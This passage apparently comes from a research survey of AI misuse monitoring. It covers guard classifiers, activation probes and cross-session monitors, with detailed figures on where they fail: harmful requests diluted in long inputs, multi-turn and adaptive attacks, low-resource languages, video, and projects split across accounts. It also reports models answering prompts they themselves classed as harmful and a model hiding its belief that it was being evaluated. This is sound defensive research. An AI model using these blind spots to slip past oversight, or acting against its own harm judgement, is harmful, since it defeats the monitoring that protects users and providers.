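A likely reason for the zeros is that LLM Guard, like several of the other products, aims mainly to recognise attempts to manipulate a model, and a direct question about a bomb contains no such attempt. Mariaccia and colleagues tested these products on harmful questions anyway, arguing that a real filter has to handle both manipulation and direct requests. A customer who relied on one as a general misuse monitor would have had almost no protection against people who asked harmful questions directly. The comparison may also favour GPT-4, which supplied the initial labels, though human reviewers checked the harmful ones.

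Classifiers that caught more harmful prompts did not always flag more benign ones. GPT-4 flagged 1.5% of the benign prompts and Lakera Guard about 10%. NeMo caught about as many direct harmful prompts as GPT-4 but flagged 19% of the benign ones.

The general models' advantage disappeared for expert advice, where users ask for guidance, such as medical or legal advice, that the model should leave to a professional. These questions look ordinary, and whether they count as misuse depends on the provider's policy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 20% of them and Lakera Guard detected 43%. Each category had 30 prompts, so this difference amounts to seven prompts.

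Models also did not always refuse prompts that they recognised as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour contradicted its own classification on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. The main concern is prompts that a model classified as harmful but answered anyway. This supports running a separate check even with the same model, but a reader pointed out in a comment on the team's blog post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, that having a model monitor itself roughly doubles the computation. Screening in stages, as Anthropic does, is one way to avoid doubling it for every request.

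These results describe products and models from early 2025. The distinction between purpose-built guards and general models has since blurred, because many newer guards are general models with additional training. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 systems of both kinds. A general model, MiMo-V2.5, still had the highest overall score, 91.9 out of 100, while the best purpose-built guard, OmniGuard-7B, scored 86.0. Additional training made two general models better at catching harmful prompts but also more likely to flag harmless ones. BELLS could not test the large providers' in-house monitors, so its results give little evidence of how OpenAI's or Anthropic's would have done.

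### Coverage by category, language and medium

A monitor's average recall can hide a category where it hardly works. Four of the best systems in *Omni-UBench* averaged about 90% accuracy on overt categories such as illegal activity and fraud, but only 73% on unlicensed professional advice and 55% on a residual group of sensitive topics such as ethics and politics. Because the test's examples ask explicitly for harmful content or for help with a harmful act, the fraud result is weak evidence that these systems would catch the bank letter, which does neither.

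*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes that the coarse categories of many guards make it hard to see which rare harms they miss. For example, a guard might detect fake lottery emails very well and invoice fraud poorly, but a single "fraud" score would average the two and hide the difference.

The language of a text can affect a classifier's performance more than the category of harm does. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 commercial and open safety classifiers on Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. They collected or generated 1,341 examples in Singlish and translated them, so the content was the same in each language. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.5 in Singlish, 18.5 in Malay and 0.6 in both Chinese and Tamil. WildGuard, an open model, fell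 from 78.9 in Singlish to 2.3 in Tamil. Qwen3Guard scored between 79 and 84 in all four languages.

An F1 of 0.6 corresponds to a recall of about 0.3%, which is practically no monitoring in that language. The high scores are harder to interpret. About 77% of the examples are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 87, higher than any of the 13 guards scored in any language. A score of 80 could therefore reflect careful classification or a tendency to flag too much. Chua and colleagues describe guards that treat a common Singlish expression of frustration, about jumping onto the train tracks, as a serious threat of self-harm.

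*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found a much milder problem, with safeguards in other languages tending to lag only slightly behind English, by an amount that varied with the type of harm. The two findings are compatible because this study examined models' own responses, while Chua's team tested separate filters. A large model may handle Tamil well even if the small classifier screening its text was trained mainly on English. A provider that has checked its model's refusals in a language therefore still has to check the monitor in that language too.

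Studies that vary both language and category soon run short of examples for each combination. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) lists the main multilingual test sets. One of them, MultiJail, covers 10 languages and 18 categories with 3,150 prompts, an average of about 17 per combination. M-ALERT has 75,000 prompts but covers only five widely used European languages. *SalamahBench* (2026) breaks Arabic down by dialect and category, but it uses guards to grade the models' answers, so it measures the models' safety, and any mistakes the guards make in a dialect affect the grades.

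Classifiers perform worst on video. In *Omni-UBench*, average recall was 86% for text alone, 89% for images, 90% for audio and 42% for video. Two of the 13 systems that could process video inflate the video average. Their recall was 98% or more, but they also flagged about half of the blank clips that Wang and colleagues used as a control. Without them, the average is 31%. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), existing guards typically treat a video as a series of still images, which loses any information that depends on the order of events.

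Combining media can also make harm harder to detect. One part of *Omni-UBench* pairs harmless text with a harmless image that together express something unsafe. Average recall on these pairs was 39%, and the two versions of OmniGuard, which did well overall, caught 5% and 8%. This is a small-scale version of harm that emerges only from a combination, except that here the classifier sees all the pieces.

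Taken together, these audits leave large parts of the grid empty:

| What the monitor has to judge | What the audits measured | What they left untested |
|---|---|---|
| English text prompts | Eleven categories in BELLS, ten in *Omni-UBench* | Rare harms within each category |
| Text in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil | Hate, sexual content, self-harm, insults, violence and "other misconduct" | Fraud, hacking and weapons as separate categories |
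| Images, audio and video sent by users | Recall by medium, and accuracy by category with the media pooled | Each category within each medium; differences between languages |
| Images, audio and video made by the model | Nothing | Every category and language |
| Actions taken through tools | Nothing | Every category and language |

These results therefore don't show how well a guard detects fraud in a Tamil voice message or hacking advice in a Malay video. Even published comparisons have gaps where guards accept different inputs or define the task differently. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a comparison of guards for text and images, leaves such results blank instead of estimating them. This is honest, but a customer choosing a guard may find no result for the risks they face.

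### Misuse that the labels miss

Filling every cell with more examples of the same kind would not show how well classifiers detect misuse that looks ordinary, because the test sets consist largely of overt harm. About half of the prompts in Hu's first test were harmful, as were 74% of those in the Jev study, 77% of the examples in Chua's and 78% of the samples in *Omni-UBench*. Researchers need many harmful examples to estimate recall precisely, but the harmless examples are often unrepresentative too. The Jev study took its harmless prompts from a collection written to look dangerous, which makes false positives more common than in normal use. When Hu filtered both prompts and responses, the filters blocked harmless prompts in 5.2% of all conversations in the benchmark and 0.12% in the replay of real traffic.

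Most of the tests also use a single prompt, or a prompt and one response. A monitor that scored perfectly on them could still miss harm spread over several sessions.

The labels are a deeper problem. Annotators decide whether an example is harmful by reading it. If someone added the bank letter to one of these test sets, they would label it harmless, and a monitor that let it through would receive credit for a correct decision. Recall on such a test is therefore recall among cases whose text reveals the harm. Let *r* be that figure. As before, let *s* be the share of harmful cases that look exactly like harmless ones, and *g* the share of lookalike requests that the provider is willing to block. Then:

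overall recall = (1 − *s*) × *r* + *s* × *g*

A monitor with a benchmark recall of 90% would have an overall recall of about 63% if *s* were 30% and *g* were 1%. If *s* were 80%, as it might be for some kinds of fraud, overall recall would fall to about 19% with no change in the benchmark score.

A test set could expose the difference by including the same letter twice, once from an honest clerk and once from a fraudster, with labels based on what each did with it. To build such a test, researchers would need to know what users did after they closed the chat, which annotators cannot learn from the text.

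## Controlled tests of monitors that read a model's internal activity

Unlike a text classifier, a probe reads the model's activations, which the model computes anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. Some researchers also hope that activations reveal harm that is hard to find in the text. The experiments so far provide much stronger evidence for the compute savings than for this ability to detect hidden harm.

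### From activations to a flag

A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers that reflects the token and the text before it. To build a probe, developers pick a layer, run labelled harmful and harmless examples through the model, and record that layer's numbers for each token. They then train a small classifier on these numbers to distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones.

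The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, multiplies each number in a token's list by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a version that averages these token scores over the whole text:

average = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) ÷ *n*

harm score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(average + *b*))

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *x*₁ is the list for the first token, *w* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant that shifts every score. Training sets *w* and *b*. The second line turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

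Suppose each token has only two activations, instead of the thousands in a real model, and training has produced the weights (2, −1) and a *b* of −1. A four-token request might then score as follows:

| Token | Activations | Token score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1.0) | 2 × 0.5 − 1.0 = 0 |
| 2 | (2.0, 0.5) | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1.0) | 2 × 0.5 − 1.0 = 0 |

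The average is 1.5, and adding *b* gives 0.5, which corresponds to a harm score of 0.62. The developers choose a threshold for flagging requests by running harmless traffic through the probe. If 1% of that traffic scores above 0.6, a threshold of 0.6 gives a false positive rate of 1% on similar traffic. With that threshold, the probe flags this request.

Adding 396 harmless tokens that each score 0 lowers the average to 0.015 and the harm score to 0.27, so the request passes even though the two high-scoring tokens are still there. A probe that used the highest token score instead of the average would give 0.92 at either length. But it would be more prone to false alarms on longer texts, which contain more harmless tokens that might score high.

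Anthropic found in 2025 that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation. It suggested using probes as the first stage of a two-stage check, and its later classifier system does this.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Averaging failed badly when Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it on long inputs. They trained probes to recognise prompts that asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, but the tests included harmful requests among large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens.

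| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
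| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh a few harmful ones. Training on long prompts solved this but cost 22 times as much. The MultiMax probe takes the highest token scores, so ordinary text cannot dilute them. It missed almost no long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts.

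The team chose the rolling-window design, which computes weighted averages within a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. This makes an isolated high score count for less than a run of high scores. In the numerical example, the highest plain average over two tokens would be 3.0, which would give a harm score of 0.88 no matter how much harmless text followed.

The new design helped much less with other difficult cases. It still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, where the harmful aim emerges over several messages, about twice as many as Flash missed. It also missed 42% of attacks written to defeat safeguards, compared with 21% for Flash. These rates partly reflect how Kramár and colleagues set the probes' thresholds, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

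A probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model check, so the team tried using the language model, Flash, only for doubtful cases. The system passed a prompt if the probe's score was very low, flagged it if the score was very high, and sent the rest to Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either detector alone. One combination did better than Flash with about a fiftieth of the computation. The error ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence that combining the detectors saves computation is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. The system also passes any harmful prompt that the probe scores very low, without sending it to Flash.

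Google has used these findings to put probes into the public versions of Gemini. But the experiments covered only prompts, and a provider also needs to know when a model starts giving harmful help.

### The Iris Cyber Probe

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on whole sessions with an agent, a model that carries out tasks through software tools. Their Iris Cyber Probe reads the internal activity of Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe updates a small memory at every token, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current one.

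A language model produced the training labels by dividing the record of each session, or *trace*, into chunks of one request, action or explanation and labelling each chunk harmful or harmless. Iris can therefore flag a harmful request, stop flagging while Beam refuses, and flag the session again if Beam later starts to help. A probe trained on one label per trace was much worse at locating the harm, though slightly better at detecting that a trace contained some.

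For comparison, Kimi K3, a general language model, read each completed chunk with the text before it. The team set both monitors' thresholds so that they flagged at most 5% of the harmless traces in a validation set, then repeated this with a limit of 1%. They tested both on 6,282 other traces:

| Result | Iris, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Iris, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
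| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful traces detected | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless traces flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

At the 5% setting, Iris detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 detected 72.7%, but they caught almost the same share of harmful traces. A harmful trace contained about nine harmful chunks on average, and one flag is enough to catch the trace. At this setting, Iris was therefore mostly better at locating the harm within a trace, which matters if the provider wants to stop a particular action. At the stricter setting, Iris also caught clearly more traces.

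Iris often flagged harmful traces early enough to be useful. Its first flag came before or during the first harmful chunk in 66% of them and later in 28%. It never flagged the other 6%. Running the probe cut Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users and a separate processor for the probe, or by 4.8% when the probe shared one of Beam's processors.

Iris's performance varied with the type of data. At the 1% setting, it caught 92% of harmful traces from the team's simulated attacks but only 73% of those from deployment. A provider that tested it only on simulations would have overestimated its recall. At low false positive rates, the three text monitors in the study were better than Iris at separating harmful from harmless requests when the requests were isolated cybersecurity ones.

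The team also replayed attacks that an automated tester, Shade, had already carried out against Beam. Shade had succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts. Iris flagged 1,195 of those successes by the end of Beam's response, leaving 87, or 0.56% of all attempts. Before monitoring, Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 harmful behaviours. With Iris, 16 of those 77 still had at least one unflagged success, which is all an attacker who can keep trying needs. Shade had no feedback from Iris, so the replay does not measure how well Iris would resist an attacker who adapted to it.

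### False alerts in long sessions

Even a monitor that very rarely flags harmless chunks can interrupt many long sessions. If each harmless chunk independently had a 0.01% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false flag would be 0.1% in a session of 10 chunks and about 9.5% in a session of 1,000.

Alfano and colleagues measured false alerts on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens. At the 5% setting, Iris flagged 0.56% of them, about 18 sessions. The rate was far below 5% because the validation traces were deliberately difficult. In sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, Iris flagged a smaller share than the other two probes. However, 18 false alerts split among six session-length groups are too few to show precisely how the rate changes with length.

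Kimi K3 flagged only one of the same sessions, but the comparison is not exact because it judged each session as a whole and used a separate threshold. Iris's 0.56% rate would still produce many false flags on a large service. If its recall on traces carried over to the earlier example of 100 million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, Iris would catch about 941 harmful conversations and flag 560,000 harmless ones, a precision of 0.17%. At the 1% setting, Iris flagged 0.09% of the coding sessions. In the same example, that setting would produce about 802 correct flags and 90,000 false ones, a precision of 0.9%.

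Some of Iris's apparent false positives may have been correct. In harmful traces, it flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% of chunks in wholly harmless traces. When the team read flagged chunks from the harmful traces, many appeared to contain harm that the labelling model had missed.

### Whether activations add information

Iris beat the text monitors on long sessions, but this does not show that Beam's activations contained information missing from the text. Iris was trained on more than a million labelled chunks, while the text monitors were general models that received a written policy and gave one answer per chunk. The training and test labels also came from the same process, so Iris could learn how that process tended to label chunks as well as the policy it applied. A fairer test of the activations would have compared Iris with a text classifier trained the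 same way.

Two experiments from October 2026 help separate these explanations. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) asked whether a monitor needs the exact computations that produced a model's answer. A model answered a question that included a hint from the user, and the monitor had to determine whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. In a second task, the hint was replaced by an instruction hidden in material the model had retrieved.

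The monitor was a small trained addition to the same model, and the team switched it on only after the exchange. One version read the model's computations from the original run. Others read what the model computed when it processed a paraphrase, the same words in a different chat format, or the same exchange with a note that it was a replay. Each version was used to predict what had happened in the original run.

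The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. On the hint task, monitors that read the original computations averaged between 0.96 and 0.98 across four models. Those that read the same words in an altered setting averaged between 0.95 and 0.97, and those that read paraphrases averaged between 0.87 and 0.91. Using the original computations raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative.

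Most of the useful information could therefore be recovered from the same words without the original run. The original computations helped more when paraphrasing the question changed the model's behaviour, which suggests they contain some information about close decisions. Neither task involved a user trying to do harm, and every version still read activations, so the result doesn't show that a text classifier would have done as well.

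Oldfield and colleagues also found that a monitor performed almost identically whether it read activations from the live exchange or from an exact rerun of the saved text. A provider that has kept the text and the model therefore probably loses little by not storing the activations.

The other experiment examined what a probe responds to. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, recommended giving the model a description of the monitoring task before reading its activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to find out why this helps. They added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, read the probe at the end of that instruction, and then removed the instruction so that the model's answer did not change.

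They used three open models and tested each probe on sets of prompts it had not been trained on. The instruction raised the average AUROC by up to about 0.04 and helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and test set. Asking the model to sort messages into "malicious" and "benign" raised AUROC barely more than asking it to sort them into "A" and "B" without explaining either label. On Llama, the gains were 0.038 and 0.036, respectively. An irrelevant sentence about the ocean gave no gain on Llama but helped somewhat on Gemma.

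The meaning of the labels did matter when the threshold allowed only 1% false positives. On Llama, average recall was 31% without an instruction, 51% with the meaningful labels and about 22% with the meaningless ones. The 51% average is still low, and recall ranged from 31% to 94% across test sets. The meaningful labels also did better on Gemma but made almost no difference on Qwen.

Asking for a choice between A and B improved the probe's ranking more than would be expected if the probe only read off a stored judgement that a message was harmful. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect true harmfulness. They cite *False Sense of Security* (2025), which found that probes could score above 98% on familiar data by learning trigger words and instruction patterns, then fail on unfamiliar data. A high score on the training distribution is therefore weak evidence that a probe will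 recognise a new form of misuse.

### What internal signals cannot supply

A probe can still be useful when a model treats a request as harmful but answers it anyway, as some models did in the BELLS tests, and the response shows no sign of this. But it cannot reveal a purpose the user never mentioned, as with the bank letter, because an honest clerk's identical request produces the same activations.

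Richer ways of reading activations do not remove this limit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description scores well if the reconstruction is close to the original. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model appeared to believe that it was being evaluated but did not mention it, which a scan of the response could not have found.

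The descriptions also included user traits, such as gender or occupation, but only those the model could infer from the context, which the user may have invented.

Anthropic already runs some production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. However, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) judged that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey's main reason for developing them is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes a model's own misbehaviour harder to notice. This reason applies less to misuse by users, because the most important evidence of it is often in the prompt or was never in the exchange.

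Internal signals are also limited to the text that the model is processing. Iris clears its memory at the start of each conversation, so it cannot connect a request with one that the same person made in an earlier conversation.

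## Experiments that link requests across sessions and accounts

A monitor that keeps records of earlier conversations can combine evidence that is too weak to act on in any one of them. One letter announcing a supplier's new bank account looks legitimate. Fifty such letters from one user account, each for a different supplier, look much less legitimate, because an honest clerk usually writes for one employer. The provider can notice this pattern only if it can link the letters to each other.

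### How weak signals add up

Suppose that each of ten requests is twice as likely to come from a harmful project as from honest work. None of them alone would justify a closer look. But if the requests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

combined ratio = 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

If one project in 100,000 is harmful, the odds become:

posterior odds = (1 ÷ 99,999) × 1,024 ≈ 0.01

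The probability of harm has risen from 0.001% to about 1%. About 99 of every 100 projects with this record would still be honest, so the provider could reasonably have a language model read the ten requests together but could not reasonably ban anyone. Seven more requests of the same kind would raise the probability above 50%.

The result depends heavily on the requests being independent, but honest users often make related requests. Someone building an online shop asks for a login page, then a payment form, then a confirmation email. If everyone who makes the first of the ten requests goes on to make the other nine, whatever their purpose, the nine add no evidence. The combined ratio is then 2 instead of 1,024, and the probability of harm is 0.002%. For each request, the correct calculation multiplies the odds of harm by how much more likely a harmful project is than an honest one to include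 that request, *given the requests before it*. A monitor that treated the requests as independent would overstate the odds 512-fold in this extreme case, and its false alarms would fall on people with large, orderly projects.

### A monitor that groups requests by similarity

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a stateful monitor for cases where someone splits one project across several accounts. Each account's conversation then looks harmless, and the provider may not know the accounts are connected.

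The system starts with an ordinary monitor that reads one conversation at a time and gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Another model turns the same text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system compares the embedding with the centres of its existing clusters and adds the request to the nearest one, or starts a new cluster if none is near enough. Each cluster keeps a list of suspicious requests, whichever accounts they came from, and counts exact copies only once. When the highest scores in a cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model decides whether to refuse the new request after reading it alongside the most suspicious earlier ones. It also reviews any request whose own score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal.

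Suppose the ordinary monitor refuses requests that score 0.9 or more, and four accounts send related requests that score 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The monitor would let all four through. If a cluster were reviewed whenever its four highest scores added up to at least 1.8, these requests would trigger a review because their scores total 2.0.

Adding scores only roughly approximates multiplying likelihood ratios, because the scores are not calibrated probabilities and the system does not measure how strongly one request predicts the next. Removing exact copies handles only the simplest kind of dependence, so the language model at the end has to account for the rest.

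The system compares each request with the cluster centres instead of with every stored conversation, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 divided projects mixed into harmless conversations from public records of coding and web-browsing agents. They repeated the test five times with new harmless conversations. A project counted as detected if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. Both monitors used the same language model as judge, so the comparison mostly reflects the effect of memory.

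| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Projects detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, memory raised recall by 6 to 12 percentage points at similar false positive rates. The monitor with memory caught roughly three to six more of the 50 projects, a modest gain. Its first refusal also tended to come earlier in the project, which matters when each completed step brings the user closer to causing harm.

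Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table shows this most clearly at high recall. With harmless traffic at a ratio of ten to one, detecting 81–87% of projects required flagging at most 3.09% of harmless conversations. At a hundred to one, detecting 85% required flagging 4.30%. A likely reason is that a larger volume of harmless traffic contains more requests that resemble pieces of the project and end up in the same clusters.

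A real service would have many more harmless conversations for each harmful one than the harder test did. The earlier example had 100,000 conversations for each harmful one, a thousand times the ratio in that test. Even a false positive rate of 1.47% would interrupt 1.47 million of the example's 100 million conversations. The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small general model. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes, but the false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of hundreds before reviewers could read every flag.

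Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. Related requests sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, so suspicion built up too slowly in each, and ambiguous requests stayed in memory long enough to cause false alarms. The final version therefore consults several nearby clusters and shows the judge only the most suspicious requests. The testers also found that the monitor, though not designed for this, caught many ordinary attempts to trick the model into helping, because people reuse variants of the same trick across accounts. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined person can still conceal enough to complete part of a project.

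### Remembering what a user has obtained

Models can now read very long texts, so a provider might try giving one the full record of a user's sessions and asking whether anything is wrong. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this on two sets of 54 scenarios. In the first set, a large amount of ordinary activity surrounded the harmful steps. The second contained scenarios rewritten so that the harm appeared only across sessions. Recall fell by about half from the first set to the second, both for a judge that read the whole log and for one that read each session separately. The logs fit easily within the model's input limit, so the whole-log judge had all the evidence but failed to connect it. Only a system that kept just the 50 most suspicious fragments had recall that held up on both sets. The test was small and used only Claude models as judges.

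A monitor that keeps only the most suspicious fragments may discard a harmless-looking piece that becomes significant when a later session supplies the rest. The system in *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) avoids ranking fragments by tracking which components of a harmful project a user has obtained, and it ignores what the user says they are for.

Experts first list the components that each kind of harmful project requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks each listed component as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet then combines the sessions, keeping a 1 wherever any session had one. For a project with four components, a user's record might develop like this:

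| Session | Components in this session | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

If the threshold were three components out of four, Magnet would flag the user after the fourth session and could show a reviewer which three components the user had. It would count the component obtained in both sessions 1 and 3 only once, so repetition could not inflate the evidence as it would if the system added up scores.

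Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two baselines on 336 scenarios. One baseline judged each session separately. The other, adapted from Azarafrooz, kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known components and judged them together. The harmful scenarios covered two kinds of project, and the harmless ones mixed real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, with failed attempts at the harmful projects.

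They do not report false positive rates, but they describe the test set as balanced, and their percentages fit an even split of 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios. The counts in the last two columns follow from that split:

| Detector | Recall | F1 | Harmful scenarios detected | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| 20 most relevant messages | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
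| Magnet | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Adding memory raised the number of detected scenarios from 75 to more than 120. Magnet detected five more harmful scenarios than the other system with memory and raised one fewer false alarm, which is too small a difference to show that a list of components is the better design. All three detectors used the same language model. Magnet and the session-by-session judge both read only the assistant's outputs, so output-based monitoring can improve considerably when it has memory.

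Six false alarms in 168 is a rate of 3.6%. If one user in 100,000 were pursuing a harmful project, that rate would produce almost 4,800 false alarms for each correct one. The rate could be higher among professionals. In an ordinary month, a web developer may collect a login form, email-sending code and hosting instructions, which Isak and Dressman give as typical components of a phishing project. Random WildChat users probably include few people with such a record.

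Magnet also relies on experts to describe the project in advance, and it links sessions through a single user ID. Isak and Dressman leave it to future work to determine which other identifiers, such as payment details or devices, would reliably connect accounts.

### Harmless users who act alike

When identifiers fail to link requests, a provider can compare the requests themselves. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that does this without any account data. Its model is trained to place pieces of the same harmful project close together, even when their topics differ, and to keep harmless requests away from them. The system blocks a new request that lands close enough to an earlier one. A second, untrained model recognises near-repeats of earlier requests and gives them the same decision as before, which limits false alarms on common questions.

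TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of the projects it had not seen in training, while flagging under 0.2% of harmless requests. In a smaller test, the first block came at about the third request on average. TwinGate's false positive rate is far lower than Brown's, but the two are not directly comparable because Brown's is per conversation and TwinGate's is per request.

The comparison with harmless requests may also have been too easy. A later study with the same lead author, by Sun and colleagues, added harmless requests for exactly the same help as the pieces of the harmful projects. None of the ten policies they tested, including an adapted TwinGate, stopped the projects without blocking more than 1% of those harmless requests. They conclude that linking by content works only if harmless requests for the same help come from groups the provider can recognise, such as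 long-standing customers who do that kind of work, and that the provider otherwise needs evidence of identity.

Groups of harmless users also complicate a provider's search for accounts that act together. Students with the same deadline ask about the same exercises, and a company's scripts send near-identical prompts from several accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* bases its argument on this kind of ordinary coordination. The paper studies groups of accounts that collect a model's answers to train a copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes real cases of this practice.

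A monitor of this kind gives every candidate group a score for how unusual its requests are as a whole, and raises an alarm if the week's highest score exceeds a threshold. Some group always has the highest score, even in a week without misuse. The provider therefore has to set the threshold by the most unusual harmless group it expects. If it accepts a false alarm in a share α of harmless weeks, the threshold is the smallest value *B* for which:

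P(highest score of any harmless group in a week ≤ *B*) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose a provider has records of 200 harmless weeks and sets α at 1%. It takes the highest group score from each week and places the threshold so that at most two of the 200 scores exceed it. The top score might be around 4 in most weeks but 9 in the few weeks when a large class had an assignment due. With three or more such weeks, the threshold would have to be at least 9, and the provider would miss a harmful group that scored 8, even in a quiet week when it was by far the strangest group on the service.

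Some harmful groups may be impossible to separate from harmless ones at any threshold. If a harmless group sending the same mixture of requests appears in a share π of weeks, a test of the requests with a weekly false-alarm rate of α can detect the harmful group at most α ÷ π of the time. If α is 1% and such a harmless group appears in one week out of ten, the limit is 10%. This extends the identical-text argument from single requests to whole groups.

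The study tested several monitors on WildChat, treating each scrambled internet address as an account. On 17 weeks of data not used in the design, its three main detectors caught the most straightforward campaigns in 86–100% of weeks. In the earlier development weeks, monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost none. But harmful accounts made up a much larger share of the traffic than they would on a large service. In simulations with realistic shares, the study found no monitor that was both sensitive and well calibrated.

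False alarms were hard to control even when nobody was misusing the model. A threshold set once, on early weeks, to cause alarms in 1% of harmless weeks caused them in 12% of later ones, because ordinary behaviour had changed. Recalculating it from whole past weeks lowered the rate to 1.8–1.9%, nearly double the target. Mixing accounts from different weeks to create artificial "normal" weeks did not work, because it broke up the harmless groups that the threshold has to allow for.

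Legitimate customers would also trigger many of the alarms. In simulations of a harmless team running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, one of the study's detectors raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. The detector responded to several accounts moving to the same unusual topic, which also happens when a company evaluates a model before buying it.

Dependence between test samples also makes these monitors' false-alarm rates more uncertain. One detector raised no false alarms in 960 samples of harmless traffic. If the samples were independent, the true rate would very probably be below 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, and samples from the same week share the same deadlines and news. If each week counts as only one independent observation, the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

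Similarity between requests seems more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one. In the study, a search for accounts with similar behaviour found 96–100% of a campaign's accounts, assuming the provider had already identified 30% of them by other means. The conditions were favourable, because the group's size was known and the threshold was chosen in hindsight.

### Searching stored conversations

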